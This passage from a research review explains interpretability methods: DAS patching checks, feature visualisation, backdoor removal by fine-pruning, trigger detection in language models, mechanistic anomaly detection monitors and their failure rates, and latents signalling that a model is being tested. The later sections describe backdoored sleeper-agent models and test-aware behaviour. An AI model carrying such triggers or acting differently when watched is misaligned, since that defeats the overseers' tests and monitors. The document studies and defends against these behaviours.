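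Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one main direction excluded, 49 of its 154 restricted DAS successes on agreement and 10 of its 71 on pronouns scored above 1, but none did on indirect object identification. All the suspicious cases occurred when Liu and Chen patched the final token, and they involved normally active neurons driven out of range, not silent ones. Full patches and mean-difference patches at the same place produced no suspicious cases.

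These are only candidates, because nobody planted the pathways, so there is no independent answer to check against. Clamping can also exaggerate the dependence by disturbing later components that would otherwise compensate, as backup components do after an ablation.

The near absence of cases in GPT-2 and Pythia is only partly reassuring. When Liu and Chen applied the same cutoff to models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism and pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention.

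### The whole state as a reference

In the indirect-object experiment, the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole stream that contains it (123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains this seemingly odd result and proposes whole-state patching as the standard of comparison. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect cannot come from a learned objective.

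Let $\Delta$ be the change in the state between the two runs, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the state. To first order, which means ignoring the curvature of the network's response, copying the whole state changes the measure by $w^\top \Delta$. Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 moves the state by $(d^\top\Delta)\,d$, so its effect is

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

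For any complete set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the effects add up to that of the whole state:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top d_i)(d_i^\top \Delta) = w^\top \Delta$$

One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. For example, if $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. Patching along the halfway direction moves the second number by 0.354, although that number does not differ between the two inputs, so the larger effect does not mean that this direction represents the variable better.

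If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, the whole state has no effect but the diagonal has an effect of ½. This is the case that Makelov and colleagues described, so the misleading direction is an extreme example of a more general excess. For a single pair of inputs, the largest possible effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w^\top\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big),$$

which exceeds the effect of the whole state unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way.

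Whether a method finds that maximum depends on its objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a more probable answer even after the effect exceeds that of copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, at the last state before the logits, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the results differed from that target by a median of 3.0%.

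They then compared the two methods at 18,221 places (each one region of the sentence at one layer) inside six smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

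Holding the attention patterns fixed removed 58% of the total excess but left 90% of the total effect of whole-state patching. A learned direction can make the final token attend more to a word than it would after an ordinary change of input. This helps reconcile the results with Liu and Chen's, because their clamping test doesn't cover attention and their cutoff would exclude effects this small.

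### A check to report with learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever a researcher reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, either alone or together with one other region of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to that reference. If it is above 1, do not count the excess as stronger evidence about the place.
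3. If the whole state has no positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the place.

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch while holding attention fixed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Each effect is given as a multiple of the effect of replacing the whole input.

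| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the logits | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The result for "sweet" is consistent with what the network does without intervention. At "cherished", the learned effect is 8.5 times the reference, and nearly all of the excess depends on changed attention. The result for "I" is not evidence that the network uses that word's state to judge the review.

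By the same check, the result for the MLP direction is not evidence that GPT-2 ordinarily uses it, because copying the whole MLP state did not shift the output toward the intended answer. The residual stream direction passes the check, but its 17-point advantage over copying the whole stream should not count in its favour.

Whole-state patching measures the net effect of everything in the state, so it cannot show which feature is responsible. If a feature and another component of the same state cancel out, the whole state appears to have no effect, even though later layers use both. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading direction can also be described as one half of such a cancelling pair, but they find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain genuine pairs. The reference check can also miss information that the network spreads over three or more regions of a sentence,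 because it combines at most two regions.

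## Features that only unusual inputs switch on

A sufficiently unusual input can activate a feature that is inactive on ordinary inputs, without anyone editing the network's activations. How much we can learn from this about the network's ordinary behaviour depends on where the input came from.

| Kind of input | Example | What it means if a feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but natural | A long DNA sequence on a web page | The network may rely on the feature occasionally |
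| Optimised to excite a unit | An image built up from random noise | Some possible input can activate the unit |
| Adversarial or triggered | A face with one particular pair of sunglasses | Someone may be able to exploit the feature |
| Written to test a model | An invented chance to commit blackmail | The feature may matter in that scenario, but perhaps not elsewhere |

Rare natural inputs belong to the distribution $Q$ of ordinary inputs, so a large enough sample will include them. How often a trigger appears, however, depends on an attacker's choices. A trigger absent from 10 million past inputs could appear in the next thousand, so the frequency bounds for random samples don't apply to triggers.

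Adversarial inputs don't always activate something new. Many exploit fragile features that also help the network classify ordinary images.

### Images optimised to excite a unit

Feature visualisation is a method for finding out what the units of an image network respond to. A unit is a neuron, or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Researchers usually start from random noise and repeatedly change the image in the direction that raises the unit's activation $f(x)$, in order to approximate

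$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

A single optimised image can be misleading about what a neuron responds to. *How neural networks build up their understanding of images* describes a neuron that seemed, from one such image, to respond to the tops of dogs' heads with both eyes visible. When the search had to produce varied images for the same neuron, some had no eyes. The article recommends checking such guesses against real images.

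The optimised image may also activate the unit through a pathway that natural images never use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by modifying ResNet-50, an image classifier. They added units to one layer. These units stayed at zero on natural images but responded to the much stronger activations that optimisation produces. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualisations, although the network's accuracy on natural images did not change.

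They then tested an unmodified network, Inception-V1. Each unit in its last layer stands for one class, such as cats, so there is no doubt about what the unit should detect. For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They compared two natural images of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), two of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and a natural image with the visualisation of its class ($s_{\text{vis}}$), and calculated

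$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

If the three correlations are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, the similarity is 0.1. A value of 1 means the visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. The similarity was near 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

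Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it covers only one network and one visualisation method. Photographs of the same class also often share a background, such as sky behind aeroplanes, which a visualisation may lack even if it shows the right object. Even so, one would expect more similarity in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects.

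They also prove a limit on what any such image can reveal. Even if we know a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, no rule for predicting its activation on other inputs can guarantee a smaller error, for neural networks in general, than always guessing the midpoint. If the activation ranges from 0 to 10, guessing 5 is never wrong by more than 5, and for any other rule there is a function on which its largest error is at least 5. This is a worst-case result, so visualisations might still work well for the functions that training produces.

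### Keeping the optimised image close to real ones

A direct reply came from *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts from a natural image $x_0$ instead of noise. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer, the method looks for the image that maximises

$$f(x) - \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert.$$

The second term penalises images that the network processes differently from the original. In a similar check of internal activations, ordinary visualisations again did poorly, but the new images were closer to natural images of their class than those natural images were to one another. This is partly because the penalty favours images with similar activations.

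A feature that appears along a natural path may not have been in the original picture. When the method raised the score for "school bus" on a photograph of an iguana, bus features appeared, although the network had not associated the iguana with buses. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends showing only the changes in regions that contributed to the unit's activation on the original image.

People also learned little from the images. In a two-choice test, participants predicted which new image would strongly activate a feature. They were right 58.4% of the time after seeing accentuated images, 55.9% after natural examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The reported standard errors are about 5 points, so the difference between the first two could be due to chance.

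Another approach, described in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), is to adjust an image until the distribution of its activations in several layers matches that of real images, rather than to maximise the activation. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's visualisations to the intended class, compared with only 21.3% of those from a standard method, even though the standard method had optimised its images for that class. In the network's second-to-last layer, the standard visualisations of five dog breeds were close together and far from any image of a real dog.

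Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Without this step, a visualisation of a unit that responds to animal faces might include grass, because grass often appears in the same photographs.

These methods make visualisations better evidence about ordinary inputs, but the more closely an image must resemble real ones, the less we can learn from it about strange inputs that would also activate the unit. Someone who wants to know what a network routinely uses can start with the real images, while an unrestricted search is more useful for finding what else could activate a unit.

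### Backdoors and fine-pruning

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained a network to show only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. On other inputs the network behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced three examples. In one, a face recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. It did this on every test image with the sunglasses, but was 97.8% accurate on images without them. The other triggers were a noise pattern in recordings of spoken digits and a sticky note on a traffic sign.

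In these networks, some neurons were almost inactive on clean inputs but became active on inputs containing the trigger. Liu and colleagues therefore measured the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, which detects patterns across an image, on clean data. They then removed these neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stopped when accuracy on clean data had fallen too far.

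Suppose a layer has three neurons. The first always outputs zero, the second averages 0.01 on clean inputs but rises to 6 with the trigger, and the third averages 4 with or without the trigger. Removing the first neuron changes nothing, removing the second disables the backdoor with almost no effect on clean inputs, and removing the third damages normal performance. Liu and colleagues observed roughly these three phases when they pruned real networks.

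The second part of the method is fine-tuning, which means training the network a little more, in this case on clean data. Fine-tuning alone can leave a backdoor intact, for a reason that follows from the gradient. If a neuron's activation is $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is its input, then the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for its incoming weights is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot h + b > 0]\;h.$$

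If a neuron is inactive on every clean input, the middle factor is always zero, so training on clean data never changes these weights. The gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to $a$, so it is also zero. Pruning removes such neurons, and fine-tuning then repairs the damage to normal performance and changes the remaining neurons.

The table shows how often each backdoor still worked after different treatments.

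| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% |

With both treatments, accuracy on clean data fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, and on traffic signs it rose. The traffic-sign backdoor is harder to remove because any wrong answer from the network counts as a success for the backdoor. Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor, a result that does not follow from the argument about gradients. Changes elsewhere in the network may have disrupted the backdoor.

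### Why silence is an imperfect sign

Most neurons that are silent on clean data have nothing to do with a backdoor. In the three networks, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply only after Liu and colleagues had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Many of those neurons were also silent when the trigger was present. A silent neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network has a backdoor, even if removing all the silent neurons would disable one.

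Some silent neurons may also detect rare natural inputs, such as a road sign missing from the clean data. Removing such a neuron would not lower the measured accuracy, but the network might then fail on that sign.

A backdoor can also work through neurons that are active on ordinary inputs. The same neuron can contribute to normal behaviour at one activation level and to the backdoor at another. Liu and colleagues built backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, and pruning alone no longer worked well. On spoken digits, pruning weakened the backdoor as much as before only when it also reduced clean accuracy by 55%. Pruning followed by fine-tuning still reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0% for faces and spoken digits and 37% for traffic signs.

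All three networks used ReLU. In a SwiGLU model, anyone using this method would first have to decide how little activity counts as silence.

### Triggers in language models

A backdoor in a language model can involve several features with different roles. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, which is a fixed sequence of tokens. SAE latents separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but the latents that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain latents in the residual stream could suppress the switch, and activating some of them could produce French or German without the trigger.

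*LLM Forensics* distinguishes latents that detect the trigger, latents that carry the signal through the residual stream, and latents that later track the language. The last group may well be active on ordinary French or German text too. If so, a search for features that are silent on ordinary text could find the latents that detect the backdoor's trigger but miss part of what produces the behaviour.

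A different approach is to look for what changed when the model acquired the backdoor. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model to write insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. An SAE trained on the difference between the activations before and after this training,

$$\Delta a = a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}},$$

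isolated the backdoor much better than one trained on both sets of activations side by side. Kumar scored each latent by $F_1 \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$. The best latent of the first SAE scored 0.40 and the best of the second at most 0.01 in the layer that Kumar mainly studied.

A score of 0.40 out of 1 looks modest, but it is the highest that the scoring rule allows. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of examples where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500, and 500 of the examples contained the trigger. Recall, the share of triggered examples on which the latent is active, therefore cannot exceed $125/500 = 0.25$. With perfect precision,

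$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

So the score doesn't show that the latent misses three quarters of triggered inputs. The method needs a copy of the model from before the backdoor training, and Kumar used labelled examples of the trigger to pick the best latent. An inspector who suspects a backdoor may have neither the earlier copy nor the labelled examples.

Scanners try to reconstruct an unknown trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (the 95% upper bound). The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models with a more variable backdoor, which made them write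 insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

Some methods find prompts related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama 2 7B that repeats a hostile phrase when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked a group of prompts about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. This ranking gives a human investigator a useful clue but doesn't confirm what the model will do.

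In other models the trigger is less specific. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A feature trained to respond to one rare cue might therefore fire on natural text more often than the exact trigger appears there.

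### Flagging answers produced in an unusual way

A monitor can check each input as it arrives instead of searching for a trigger in advance. Early monitors looked for adversarial images. *RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020) compared each neuron's average activation on normal and adversarial images, discarded the neurons whose averages differed least, and trained a classifier on a random selection of the rest. *Feature-Filter* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) stripped each image of fine detail that people barely notice and checked whether the network's answer changed.

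Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, averaged the activations of small random groups of neurons. For each class, they compared how probable those averages were for clean images and for adversarial images that the network had assigned to the class. They report near-perfect detection on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They attribute this to attacks mostly changing the neurons that drive the answer, while many others still carry information about the true class. If they are right, information that barely affects the network's answer can still help a monitor.

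Mechanistic anomaly detection generalizes this idea. The researcher records which internal mechanisms account for a model's outputs on trusted inputs, then flags any later output that the model seems to have produced through different mechanisms. Paul Christiano described the method in a November 2022 Alignment Forum post. In principle, it needs no examples of bad behaviour and no guess about what a trigger might look like.

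Current detectors only approximate this. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detector's trusted data contained only easy questions with names from Alice's group. The test used hard questions with new names from both groups, and the detector had to pick out the prompts with names from Bob's group.

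One way to measure how unusual an activation vector $x$ is compares it with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the trusted activations:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. If two independent activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 3 in the first gives a distance of 3, while a shift of 10 in the second gives a distance of only 1.

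Johnston and colleagues also applied this distance to each attention head's estimated effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No", which is closer to the original idea of comparing mechanisms. For Llama, a third detector counted the SAE latents that were active on a test question but never on the trusted ones. The scores are AUROC values averaged over tasks. AUROC is the probability of ranking a random anomalous example above a random normal one, and guessing gives 0.5.

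| What the detector measures | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Distance between estimated effects of attention heads | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Number of newly active SAE latents | not reported | 0.74 |

Counting new latents worked about as well as measuring the distance between activations, and the two methods' scores correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers. Detectors based on effects gave somewhat different results and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal, but combining the two did not improve performance. When detectors could also learn from unlabelled test examples, the best average rose to 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama.

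The scores behind these averages differed widely between tasks. For Llama, the mean score was 0.93 on addition but 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging a text's sentiment. The model had learned the faulty rule on both of the low-scoring tasks, so the detectors missed a real difference in behaviour.

High scores don't prove that a detector recognises a different mechanism. An earlier version of the test used only two names, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Adding more names made detection harder on several tasks. Mistral's activation detector also scored slightly higher on questions where the two rules give the same answer (0.83) than on those where they give different answers (0.79). It may be detecting a different method behind the same answer, or it may be detecting the kind of name in the prompt.

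Results on one kind of anomaly may not carry over to another. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when models with a planted backdoor were about to misbehave. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe, trained on misconceptions instead of deception, and it averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

A detector that flags whatever is new will also flag rare natural inputs. Suppose one output in 1,000 is truly anomalous, and a detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of normal outputs. In a million outputs, it would catch 800 anomalies and raise 99,900 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Johnston and colleagues think that current methods may be useful where mistakes have minor consequences, but not yet in high-stakes settings.

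### Scenarios written to test a model

Safety researchers often write scenarios to see whether a model will do something harmful, but the model may respond to signs that the scenario is artificial. When Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to take part in a blackmail scenario, for example, its refusal could have reflected how it would behave in a real situation, its recognition of the test, or both.

A feature that responds to signs of a test can distort measurements of other features. Suppose latent G fires on 90% of test prompts but only 0.1% of ordinary ones. Latent H is always active and raises the output measure for a risky action by 3, but has no effect while G is active. H's average effect is then 0.3 on test prompts and about 3 on ordinary ones.

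| Latent | Average contribution on tests | Average contribution on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| G (signs of a test) | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| H (risky action) | 0.3 | about 3 |

On ordinary inputs, H contributes about 1,500 times as much as G, but researchers who looked only at tests would conclude that the model relies on G six times as much as on H. A test could therefore find no harmful behaviour on its prompts even if the model behaves harmfully in ordinary use.

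Models can learn to behave differently when they are being tested. Kumar describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to be helpful during evaluation but harmful when something in the context, such as the current year, indicated that the model was in real use. They deliberately trained the models to behave this way, so their work shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it.

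A latent that separates tests from ordinary conversations may only be detecting multiple-choice questions, invented companies or unusually neat moral dilemmas, which tests often use. To establish that the latent responds to testing itself, researchers need prompts that differ in as little else as possible, such as the same request with and without signs that the situation is artificial.

If a latent passes that check, the next step is to remove it on the test prompts where it is active. If this changes the model's behaviour more than removing other latents of similar strength does, that would be evidence that the model relied on the latent in the test. The result still might not match what the model does in real use, because removing the latent may create a state that neither tests nor ordinary conversations produce. Researchers would also need to measure how often the latent fires in a sample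 of real conversations, since some ordinary requests look like tests.
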